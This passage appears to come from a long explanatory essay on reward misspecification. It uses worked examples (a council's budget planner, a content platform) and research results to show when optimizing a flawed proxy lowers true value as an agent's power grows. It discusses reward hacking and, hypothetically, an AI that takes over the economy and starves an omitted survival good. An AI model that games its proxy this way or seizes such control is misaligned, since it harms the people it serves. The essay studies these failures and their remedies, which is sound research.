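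The danger rises as training continues. By a further theorem, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. Each turn brings the path closer to a right angle with the proxy vector, so a smaller angular error is enough to make the true return fall.

### How often the true reward fell

To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random reward functions and set a share of the values to zero. They treated one function as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They trained policies on each proxy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, from nearly random behavior to nearly perfect maximization. More power here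 means a more thorough search of the same environment.

Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. Falls were less common and smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. In a follow-up with random environments, the correlation between the angle and the size of the fall was 0.29.

The blends range from the true reward to a second reward drawn independently of it, so many of the proxies were badly wrong. The 19.3 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a small weight error does harm. It also counts falls of any size, and most were probably slight. When the researchers varied the number of states, the fall averaged only about 2 to 3 percent of the range between the worst and best policies, including runs with no fall. This average did not differ significantly between smaller and larger environments.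 An error can still do harm without causing a fall, because a path can climb steadily and end at a corner well below the best one.

The angle also depends on how large the errors are, not just on how many rewards are wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes proxies that differ from the true reward only by a bonus on three transitions, so all but three of the weights are exactly right. The researchers picked the transitions that a bad policy visits most and made the bonus large enough for the proxy to favor bad behavior. In three random environments, the policies that scored best on the proxy ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return.

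### Stopping before the turn

If the trouble comes from the turns, an agent could stop before a dangerous one. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for doing so when the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Consider a step in some direction. Among the reward vectors within θ of the proxy, the one that fares worst lies θ further away from that direction than the proxy does. The step lowers its return if the angle between the step and the proxy, plus θ, is more than 90 degrees. This is equivalent to

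(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)

The agent stops as soon as the next step would satisfy this inequality. The proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, so all later steps would satisfy it too. Of all the policies along the path, the one at the stopping point has the highest return under the least favorable reward within θ.

For the planner with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 and a θ of 11.4 degrees, sin θ is 0.20. Along the budget line, the proxy rises at only 0.10 of its original rate, which is below sin θ, so the planner stops at the turn with a value of 49.5 and loses 10 percent instead of 18. But the rule also stops the planner with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, even if it knows that its error is exactly 4.6 degrees, because it doesn't know the error's direction. That planner stops at 50.1 and loses 9 percent, when carrying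 on would have lost nothing.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but often at a high price. These are the shares of true reward lost by stopping early, for one of the two training methods (the other gave similar results):

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
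| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The average losses from stopping early are several times larger than the typical fall that the rule prevents, although the two figures come from different samples of environments. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping where avoiding a fall is essential. The loss was smaller when θ was small, which is when the proxy is already good. The rule also offers no protection if the designer underestimates θ, and in the worst case the fall is then as large as it would be without the rule.

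A designer who can learn more about the true reward can resume optimizing after stopping. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure in which the designer pauses whenever the next step might lower the true return, obtains a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ, and then continues. They prove that this reaches the optimal policy for the true reward after a finite number of pauses. The proof relies on the polytope having only finitely many sides. Once θ is below some positive angle, no side can turn the path in a direction that lowers the true return, so the proxy doesn't have to become perfect.

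Other methods limit how far the agent moves from familiar behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes policies whose discounted visit counts differ from those of an existing policy, and proves that a suitable penalty of this kind improves the true reward. In its experiments, this worked better than the more common penalty on changes in action probabilities.

### Distances between reward functions

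The angle belongs to a wider family of distances between reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, first remove differences that cannot affect how policies rank, then scale both functions to the same size and measure how far apart they are. They prove that if the proxy ranks one policy at least as high as another, then choosing it costs at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

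where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any two reward functions there is some pair of policies for which the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

Within a fixed environment, this settles the dispute in favor of proportionate losses, if one measures regret as a share of the range from worst to best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of the distance that runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. The planner's proxy weights of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.10 from the true weights on this scale, and the loss is 18 percent of the range.

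An earlier distance called EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it is convenient when the designer doesn't know where the agent will act. It also gives a limit on regret, but this limit scales with the size of the reward function instead of the range of achievable returns. Skalse and colleagues show that a small EPIC distance can therefore coexist with regret that is large relative to that range. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with actual regret, and the comparable version of their own distance had 0.86. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) has since added a distance, with its own limit on regret, for cases where data cover few of the possible transitions.

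The tighter guarantee depends on the environment, because the distance and the constant U are both specific to one set of states, actions and transition probabilities. If an agent gains new actions, the environment changes, and in the new one the same two reward functions may be further apart and U may be larger.

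## What a larger reachable set does to the loss

An agent that gains money, tools or authority has more options than it had when its loss was first measured. If its weight errors stay the same, its relative regret can stay constant, shrink towards zero or rise towards 100 percent. It rises if the agent overweights a feature that keeps adding proxy value after gains in what the principal wants have slowed.

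### Losses that keep pace with the gains

In three of the earlier examples, the relative loss is the same at any scale. The council's planner loses the equivalent of 2 percent of the budget with logarithmic value and 1.9 percent of the best value with square roots. With linear value over a ball, regret grows with the radius but stays the same fraction of the best value. The relative loss also stays the same at any scale if the square root is replaced by another power, as long as all the features share it.

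In all these cases, the larger reachable set is a scaled-up copy of the smaller one. Multiplying every amount by ten doesn't change how the proxy or the true value ranks the possible splits, so the planner picks the same split and loses the same share.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that a logarithmic scale is often more appropriate for large quantities of resources, because returns diminish. On such a scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as any other doubling. But the 2 percent stays constant only if the proxy also measures the value of every feature on that scale.

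### A worthless good with a weight of 0.01

Suppose now that the council cares only about health, and that x₁ units of spending on health are worth √x₁. The planner values health correctly but also gives a small weight to street lamps. The town already has enough lamps, so x₂ units of spending on more of them are worth nothing:

V = √x₁

U = √x₁ + 0.01·x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = B

The next unit of health adds 1/(2√x₁) to the proxy, and the next unit of lamps adds 0.01. Health adds more until x₁ reaches 2,500, and every unit after that goes to lamps.

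| Budget | Spent on health | Best value | Value obtained | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 100,000,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |

A smaller error delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. With a weight of ε on lamps, health spending stops rising at 1/(4ε²), and its value never exceeds 1/(2ε). At ε = 0.001, the planner makes no mistake up to a budget of 250,000, but at a budget of a million it still loses half the best possible value. For any ε above zero, then, the relative loss becomes intolerable at some budget, as the fragility claim requires. Opponents of the claim can reply that an error ten times smaller is harmless over a range of budgets a hundred times wider.

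The budget also determines whether better search helps. A planner who splits the money at random gets two thirds of √B on average. With a budget of 2,500 units, that is 33, while a planner who searches perfectly gets 50. With a million units, the random planner gets 667 and the perfect one still gets 50. Above 5,625 units, the council does better on average with the random planner.

The council would learn nothing about the error from watching the planner handle small budgets, because its plans are the best possible for budgets up to 2,500 units. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a human version of this. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty now. With much more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying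 God, and each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that people might largely agree on good outcomes if they reflected for long enough.

This is consistent with the rule that regret is at most twice the proxy's largest error. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) also proves a version of the rule for agents that act over many steps. The rule gives a fixed limit on regret only if the error at every outcome has a fixed limit, and here only the weight error is fixed. The error at an outcome is 0.01 times the amount spent on lamps, so it can reach 1 with a budget of 100 and 10,000 with a budget of a million. With the larger budget, the rule limits regret only to 20,000, which is no use when the best possible value is 1,000.

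*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a sharper upper limit on regret that treats underestimates and overestimates separately. The limit is the largest overestimate of any option plus a term that is small if the proxy does not badly underrate at least one reasonable option. One large overestimate is enough to cause high regret, and adding options can raise the largest overestimate but never lower it. For the planner, the limit rises from 1 at a budget of 100 to 975 at a budget of a million, where the actual regret is 950.

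### How the shape of the true value changes the result

In every row below, the planner mistakenly gives worthless lamps a weight of 0.01. Only the value of health changes from row to row, in both the proxy and the true value.

| Worth of x₁ units of health | Health spending stops at | Loss at 10,000 | Loss at 1,000,000 | Loss at 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | never | none | none | none |
| x₁^0.8 | 3.3 billion | none | none | 99% |
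| √x₁ | 2,500 | 50% | 95% | 99.995% |
| log(1 + x₁) | 99 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 1 − e^(−x₁) | 4.6 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If value is linear, a unit of health always adds 1 and a unit of lamps always adds 0.01, so the planner never buys a lamp. In the last row, value instead saturates, levelling off at a ceiling of 1. With a million units, the planner spends all but five on lamps, yet the council loses only 1 percent, because the five units spent on health already provide 99 percent of the value that health can. The loss in this row settles at exactly ε, the weight error.

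The fragile cases are in between, where the true value keeps growing but more slowly than the proxy value of lamps. The budget at which trouble starts is more than a million times higher with x₁^0.8 than with a square root.

A ceiling on value protects the council only if the planner gets close to it before turning to lamps. Suppose health is worth √x₁ up to a ceiling of 1,000. The planner still stops at 50, so the loss climbs to 95 percent and stays there. Neth mentions that unbounded utility functions cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, which is a reason to expect some ceiling, but not to expect a low one.

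Like any relative regret, these percentages depend on where the scale puts zero, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also cautions. Here, zero is a town with no health spending. If life in the town were worth 1,000 before any health spending, the 95 percent loss would become 47.5 percent. Adding that 1,000 only slows the rise in percentage loss under a square-root value function, because the best value eventually becomes much larger than 1,000, but it lowers the loss permanently if value saturates.

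In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts the fragility claim for long-term goals, at least if they don't put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right." In the table, the planner's proxy gives health its full weight and exactly the right function. This is enough in the saturating case, where the council gets 99 percent of the best value. In the square-root case, it gets 5 percent at a budget of a million and less as the budget grows. So an exactly right component is enough only if the planner keeps giving it resources over the other components, or has given it nearly everything it can use before stopping.

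### When the extra good does slight harm

So far the council has ended up with less than it could have had, but more resources have never made it worse off. That changes if the lamps are slightly harmful, for example because they disturb people's sleep. Let each unit of lamps lower the true value by 0.001, so that the weight error is now 0.011. The proxy is the same as before, and so are the planner's choices:

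| Budget | Value obtained, √x₁ | Value obtained, 1 − e^(−x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 42.5 | −9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | −947.5 | −999 |

With a square root, the true value peaks at a budget of 2,500 and falls after that. If the town began with 100 units, all spent on health, it is worse off than at the start once the budget exceeds 42,500. That is 425 times its original budget, and the proxy is wrong by about a hundredth on one feature.

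The saturating case is now the first to go wrong, though it looked safe when lamps were merely worthless. Health contributes at most 1, and about 1,000 units of lamps cancel that out. Strongly diminishing returns limit what the principal can lose by missing out on good things, but they also limit the benefits available to offset the harm from lamps. Only linear value is still safe, because the planner then buys no lamps.

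The true value falls without limit here because the harm is linear. If people got used to the light and the harm leveled off at 10, the true value would end up at about 40 in the square-root case and about −9 in the saturating case.

### The condition on growth rates

Power functions make the general pattern explicit. Let health be worth x₁^a, and let the proxy add ε·x₂^b for the worthless good, where a is below 1 and b is positive and no greater than 1. As the budget grows, the relative loss does one of the following:

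- If b is less than a, it shrinks towards zero.
- If b equals a, it stays constant.
- If b is greater than a, it rises towards 100 percent.

The size of ε doesn't affect which of these happens, only how large the loss is when b equals a and how soon it arrives when b is greater. With a and b both at ½, a weight of 0.01 on lamps leaves the result 0.005 percent below the best value at any budget, but with b at 1, the same weight leaves it 95 percent below at a budget of a million.

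The loss can take a very long time to arrive if the two exponents are close. The planner spends equal amounts on the two goods when each gets

(a/(εb))^(1/(b − a))

units. For a = ½ and b = 1, that is 2,500 each, or a budget of 5,000. For b = 0.6 it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ each, and with a budget of a million the planner would spend only about 500 units on lamps. So a difference in growth rates guarantees amplification only for a principal who can imagine budgets growing without end. For any actual agent, the size of the difference matters as much as its sign.

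The condition also requires the fast-growing feature to be one that the principal doesn't want. Suppose that lamps are really worth 0.01 a unit and the proxy gives them 0.02, while health is still worth the square root of the amount spent on it. The weight error is 0.01, as before, and it doubles the weight on lamps. The planner now stops spending on health at 625 units instead of the ideal 2,500. It loses 25 units of value in health and gains 18.75 in lamps, for a regret of 6.25. Regret is the same at every budget of 2,500 or more, because both the planner and an ideal agent spend all further money on lamps. At a budget of a million units, it is 0.06 percent of the best possible value.

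An error in the opposite direction has a similar effect. If the proxy gives lamps a weight of 0.005 when they are worth 0.01, regret is 25 at any budget above 10,000. In these examples, getting the fast-growing feature's weight wrong by a factor of two adds a fixed amount of regret, which approaches zero as a share of the achievable value as the budget grows. Regret keeps growing only if the proxy rewards a worthless or harmful feature or gives no weight to a valuable one.

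*All I know is Goodhart* gives an example of a badly wrong proxy that remains useful as power grows. An agent maximizes the number of pieces of metal it produces, while the true value is twice the number of pieces minus the number of true nails. With more power, the agent makes more metal, and the true value rises massively, though less than it would under the policy that maximizes it. The essay observes that people who invoke Goodhart's law rarely have such goals in mind. They picture a principal who wants true nails, which an agent rewarded for pieces of metal has no reason to make. Their pessimism depends on an assumption about what people value as well as on any facts about optimization.

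### A parallel in population ethics

A similar condition on growth rates appears in work on moral uncertainty, with credences in place of weights. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, consider someone who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. On the Total View, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, while on the Average View it is the average. One way to decide is to multiply each option's value on each view by one's credence in that view, add the results and choose the option with the highest total.

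An action might slightly benefit people alive today but also carry some risk of human extinction. The more people who might live in the future, the worse this action is on the Total View, with no limit to how bad it can be. On every rival view examined that favors the action, the gain stays below some finite limit. With enough possible future people, the Total View therefore determines the choice even for someone who gives it very little credence. If that person also gives some credence to close relatives of the Total View, one of those may determine the choice instead. At a credence of 1 percent, the Total View prevails once the stakes on it are more than 99 times as large as on its rivals.

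A view's stakes don't have to grow in absolute terms for it to prevail. In another of their cases, the choice is whether to add one person whose life is worth living but below average. As the existing population grows, the stakes on the Total View stay the same, while the stakes on the rival views fall towards zero or are zero throughout. The Total View prevails again because the ratio of its stakes to theirs still grows without limit.

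Greaves and Ord do not describe this as a mistake. A low credence in a view may be reasonable, whereas the planner's weight on lamps is an error. They say that some readers may take the result as a reason to reject this way of deciding, and they have some sympathy with that reaction. The same arithmetic applies to the planner. A small weight, like a small credence, becomes important when it multiplies something that outgrows everything else.

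Their result requires a scale for comparing the views that doesn't change with the size of the population. Rescaling each view so that the gap between its best and worst options always counts the same would remove the effect, for the planner too. Suppose the proxy counted health value and lamps as fractions of the most that the budget could buy, with a weight of 0.01 on the lamp fraction. The planner would then spend everything on health at any budget. But the importance of a single lamp would depend on how much money the town had, and Greaves and Ord list this kind of dependence on the available options as a formal problem for such methods. The phrase "the same weight error at a larger budget" is also ambiguous, because an error of 0.01 per lamp matters more as the budget grows, while an error of 0.01 on the lamp fraction does not.

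### Larger spaces and extreme solutions

People often say powerful optimizers are dangerous because larger spaces of options push solutions to extremes. Neth quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to "extreme values", and that this is highly undesirable if we care about one of them.

The planner's results support only part of this explanation. With logarithmic value or a shared exponent, a larger budget doesn't make the split more extreme. With linear value, the plan is as extreme as possible at every budget, and it is also the best plan. In the saturating case, the plan becomes more extreme as the budget grows, with 99.9995 percent going to lamps at a budget of a million units, but the loss remains at 1 percent. The explanation works for the square root, where the share going to health shrinks while the council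 still has much to gain from health.

The theorem behind the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues gives a stronger result about extreme outcomes, though for a fixed reachable set. For any undominated outcome, however lopsided, some proxy that increases with every valued feature ranks it highest. The worst undominated outcome is therefore the worst that such a proxy can lead to. For the original council, which gave equal weight to the square roots of health and income, that outcome is spending the whole budget on one of the two. When the budget grows from 100 units to a million, the value of this outcome rises from 5 to 500, while the best achievable value rises from 7.07 to 707. Even the worst such proxy therefore loses the same 29 percent of the achievable value at both budgets.

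A larger space can also contain more options of the same general kind without allowing larger amounts of anything. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (2019) studies an AI that picks the business strategy with the highest returns from a set in which some strategies are unethical and may have better or more variable returns. It measures how much the search for returns raises the odds of picking an unethical strategy. If returns follow a normal distribution, this odds ratio grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from a thousand strategies to a million about doubles it. If returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, the ratio quickly levels off as strategies are added. The paper advises regulators and owners of AI systems to sample the available strategies and check which kind of distribution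 the returns follow.

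## When the proxy leaves something out entirely

The planner who bought lamps had a proxy that counted something worthless. A proxy can also give no weight to something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares this mistake to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgot about food and starved. The paper uses a model to find out when optimizing an incomplete proxy does more harm than good.

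Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of features, and the principal wants more of each. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with each feature. Each feature also has a minimum level. The proxy increases with every feature it counts but omits at least one, because the designers cannot list or measure everything they care about. The agent starts from the present state and changes the world gradually, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest reachable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's route. More power here means more time to optimize, which amounts to a more thorough search of a fixed set of reachable states.

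### Why the agent empties the features it doesn't count

Their Theorem 1 is that if the agent's path settles at some final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. For the proof, suppose that an omitted feature is above its floor in the final state. Lowering it a little frees resources that the agent can spend on a feature the proxy counts. This raises the proxy score, because the omitted feature isn't part of it. The agent could therefore still improve its score, so this was not the final state.

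This proof does not use the true value, so the agent strips an omitted feature whether it is vital or trivial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result may not be bad. For example, a planner whose proxy omitted lamps would buy none, which is what the council wanted.

The paper's main example is a content recommendation platform whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four features. No feature can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to no more than 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. The best plan sets each feature at 5, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. An agent that maximizes this proxy raises both to √50, or about 7.07, and drops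 the other two to zero, for a true value of about 14.1. With three features in the proxy, the true value would be about 17.3, and with only one, it would be 10.

Whether the agent leaves the platform worse off depends on where the four features started. It has done harm if they started at 3, 3, 5 and 5, which were worth 16, but a little good if they started at 2, 2, 5 and 5, which were worth 14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own runs, which began with high diversity and well-being, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two features the proxy counted.

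*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI that has taken over the economy and maximizes consumption, but whose measure of consumption omits a good that people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. Supplying the good uses resources and adds nothing to the score, so the AI cuts it to its minimum, typically zero. In one variant, the AI at first has no way to produce the other goods without this one. People then survive until it discovers how to do so, which means that the flaw in the objective, though present from the start, does no damage until the AI's options expand.

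### When the true value can fall without limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an omission can reduce true value to any level u, however low. Under a condition that Neth calls Compactness, the floor for any omitted feature can be set low enough that an agent fully optimizing the proxy will bring true value down to u or below. This holds for every increasing proxy that omits something. If Compactness fails, the result fails for at least one such proxy.

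The condition is that, if the floors are ignored, the states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u form a compact set for every u. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will therefore eventually either run out of resources or make the world worth less than u.

The proof extends the one for Theorem 1. Because the set is compact, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. If an omitted feature is above its floor in that state, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a counted one. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. Any state that scores at least as high must also be worth less than u, and an agent that approaches the maximum proxy score must eventually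 reach such states.

The two-feature example from Neth shows the effect of the floor. Let x be happiness and y beauty. With 2ˣ + 2ʸ limited to 20, maximizing x alone instead of x + y led to a true value of 4.25, but only because beauty could not fall below zero. With lower floors, the result is as follows:

| Floor on beauty | Happiness reached | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
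| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the agent gives up 100 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness. Lowering a floor gives the agent more options, so the unlimited harm in Theorem 2 comes from those new options rather than from better search.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the content platform as a case that meets the theorem's conditions, but its true value cannot become arbitrarily low. The constraint squares each feature, so a well-being of −3 uses as many resources as a well-being of 3. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, and the true value stops falling at 14.1, however low well-being is allowed to go. Harm can be unlimited only if lowering a feature keeps freeing resources no matter how low the feature already is.

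They also give a sufficient condition for Compactness that is easier to check. The *sensitivity* of a feature is the true value gained from one more unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is their symbol for the true value. Compactness holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its feature grows, if both the true value and the cost are sums of separate terms for each feature, and if another unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed amount. The first requirement is a form of diminishing returns, which stop a planner with slightly wrong weights after a short move. An agent that ignores a feature has no reason to stop, and as it goes on, it gives up more and more true value for each unit of resources it moves.

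When value and the constraint are both linear, Compactness can fail and an omission can be harmless. In Neth's example, the true value is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. A proxy that counts only y puts everything into y, which is also the best plan. Omitting x is a weight error of a third, but like other errors that leave the agent at the right corner, it loses no value. A proxy that counted only x, however, would do unlimited damage as the floor on y fell. So when Compactness fails, the theorem's conclusion is false for some incomplete proxy, but others may still be ruinous.

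### Floors and balance

Neth finds Compactness both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some feature's floor is low enough. For example, if both features start at 2 and beauty has a floor of zero, the principal still gains slightly.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than some level u, then every state that meets the resource constraint is worth at least u, and those states extend downwards without end if the floors are ignored. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which ranks all outcomes in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The agent still makes the same choices and drives beauty to zero, but Compactness no longer holds.

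The new scale does shrink the loss, however. The best outcome is now worth 0.9987 and the outcome the proxy ranks highest is worth 0.986, a relative regret of 1.3 percent, compared with 36 percent on the original scale. A limit on how bad things can get doesn't stop the agent from going to an extreme, but it can make the resulting loss much smaller.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. By Theorem 1, the agent ends with every omitted feature at its floor, so it cannot end at a best state, and regret is positive. The two-feature example meets this condition because the best outcome has beauty at 3.32.

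*Actual Balance* is a condition under which the agent must leave the principal worse off than at the start. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every reachable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. In the two-feature example, where no state with beauty at zero is worth more than 4.25, a start with both features at 3 meets the condition and a start with both at 2 fails it.

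Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If each feature were a party to a negotiation over resources, a good settlement would not leave every party outside the proxy with nothing. For Actual Balance, the example is an academic department that maximizes its publication count. Publishing more papers that are slightly less significant is perhaps acceptable, but publishing many papers with no significance at all would be worse than what the department publishes now. This seems plausible for very important features, but less so for minor ones.

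Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The content platform that started at 3, 3, 5 and 5 fails it, because with well-being at zero the other three features could still be worth 17.3, more than the starting total of 16. But the agent also reduces diversity to zero and ends at 14.1, so harm still occurs. To establish harm, it would be enough to compare the start with states in which all the omitted features are at their floors.

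These conditions depend only on how outcomes rank, so the scale used to measure value doesn't affect whether they hold. For the same reason, they don't show how large the loss is. Neth measures that separately, by regret and by the loss relative to the start. Regret is also the most value a principal should give up to find out the true value and have the agent maximize that instead. Neth also stresses that all these results concern the end of the process. Without further assumptions about the agent's route, they don't imply how soon the harm comes.

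### From a small weight to no weight

The theorems concern features with a proxy weight of exactly zero, and it is not obvious that a very small weight is any better. The council's planner provides a test. Suppose again that health and income have true weights of 0.5 each. If income's proxy weight is ŵ, the formula for logarithmic regret implies that the town does as well as it would with the right weights and a fraction 2√(ŵ(1 − ŵ)) of the money. The table gives the equivalent loss of budget, with square-root values for comparison:

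| Proxy weight on income | Loss, logarithmic value | Loss, square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 49% |
| 0.000001 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 0 | no finite bound on regret | 50% |

With square roots, a town that spends nothing on income loses only half the worth of its budget, so a weight of 0.01 is already almost as bad as a weight of zero. With logarithms, the same town is worse off than a well-run town with any budget above zero, and more money doesn't help because the planner spends all of it on health.

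The size of the budget doesn't affect any of these losses, but the quality of the search does. With logarithmic values, a planner who splits the money at random loses the equivalent of 26 percent of the budget on average. A planner who searches perfectly loses less than that if income's proxy weight is above about 0.16, and more if it is below.

Most of the errors in the table are large, since income deserves a weight of 0.5. When a feature deserves only a small weight, the outcome depends even more on what happens at the floor. Suppose the true weights are 0.01 for income and 0.99 for health. With square-root values, the loss from omitting income is about 0.01 percent of the budget. With logarithmic values, the loss is 1.4 percent at a proxy weight of 0.001 and 7.9 percent at 0.000001, but it still has no finite bound at zero. If people cannot do without a feature, including it in the proxy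 matters far more than giving it the correct weight.

Neth's two-feature example turns out to be a logarithmic budget as well. Let X = 2ˣ and Y = 2ʸ be amounts of money. The constraint is then X + Y ≤ 20, and the true value is the sum of the base-two logarithms of X and Y. Setting the floor on beauty at zero guarantees it one of the 20 units, and lowering the floor shrinks the guaranteed amount towards nothing. If the guaranteed amount stays at one unit while the budget grows, a small weight and a zero weight have very different effects:

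| Budget | Best value | Regret, weight of 0.01 on beauty | Regret, beauty omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.9 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.9 | 4.7 | 17.9 |

At a budget of 20, any weight up to 0.05 leaves beauty at its floor, so a weight that small is no better than none. Once the budget passes 100, the agent with a weight of 0.01 starts to spend on beauty. Its regret then stays at 4.7, which shrinks towards zero as a share of the best value. The regret of the agent that omits beauty grows without limit and approaches half of the best value. Greater power therefore keeps increasing the loss from omitting beauty here, but beyond a certain point it doesn't increase the loss from underweighting it.

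This depends on diminishing returns. With linear values, a weight that is slightly too low can be as bad at any budget as a weight of zero.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy like their restaurant agent's, which counts every feature but trades them off at the wrong rates, a tradeoff proxy. They prove that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst reachable outcome for some true value, but only if the reachable set contains an outcome that neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. They describe such sets as possible but "not terribly natural". A council that can leave money unspent doesn't face such a set, because spending nothing is the worst plan and almost any other plan dominates it.

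Tradeoff proxies can still lead to very lopsided outcomes, but they can use any formula that increases with every feature, which gives them much more freedom than a proxy with wrong weights. By contrast, a planner with the right square-root functions and any positive weight on income always spends something on income, because the first unit adds so much value. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. They note that estimating how often one would arise requires assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce, and their model includes no such assumptions.

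### Holding the omitted features fixed

Marklund and colleagues say it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of the two.

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the features that the proxy omits. The designers then define the proxy as the true value with those features fixed at their present levels. The proxy equals the true value in every state the agent is allowed to reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. Suppose the content platform starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total value of 16. Keeping diversity and well-being at 6 uses 72 of the 100 units, and the agent uses the rest to raise revenue and engagement quality to √14 each. The total is then 19.5, compared with 14.1 for the unrestricted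 agent and 20 for the best plan.

It is hard to get an agent to keep a large set of features unchanged when nobody has listed them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this will probably remain so. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that keeping them unchanged may not even be desirable. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, for example, the agent has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The remedy therefore suits only a world in which nothing but the agent causes change.

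### Updating the proxy

The other remedy is to let the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This gives no guarantee on its own, because in the worst case the agent destroys a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only when doing so lets it raise the features it counts. The principal gives it a proxy made up of the features with the highest sensitivities at that moment. The agent then moves resources from features where they add less true value to features where they add more, so any gain in the proxy is a true gain, at least near the present state. The sensitivities change further away, so the principal must supply a new proxy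 before the agent gets that far. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, noted that the frequency of updates matters even if every change is reversible.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each update, the proxy contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive features, and the agent holds all the others fixed. On the platform at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a unit of attention adds three times as much value to revenue as to diversity, so the agent moves attention from diversity to revenue. After enough such exchanges, all four features approach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best reachable state if, as a feature grows, increasing it further never adds more value or takes fewer resources than before.

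Neth objects that these remedies assume the original problem is already solved. Different features become the most sensitive at different times, so the principal must be able to measure all of them, but designers use proxies because they cannot do this. Calculating a sensitivity also requires the true value, and a principal who knew that could give it to the agent. The same NeurIPS reviewer made this second point, and added that the paper shows that frequent updating is sufficient but not necessary to avoid the harm.

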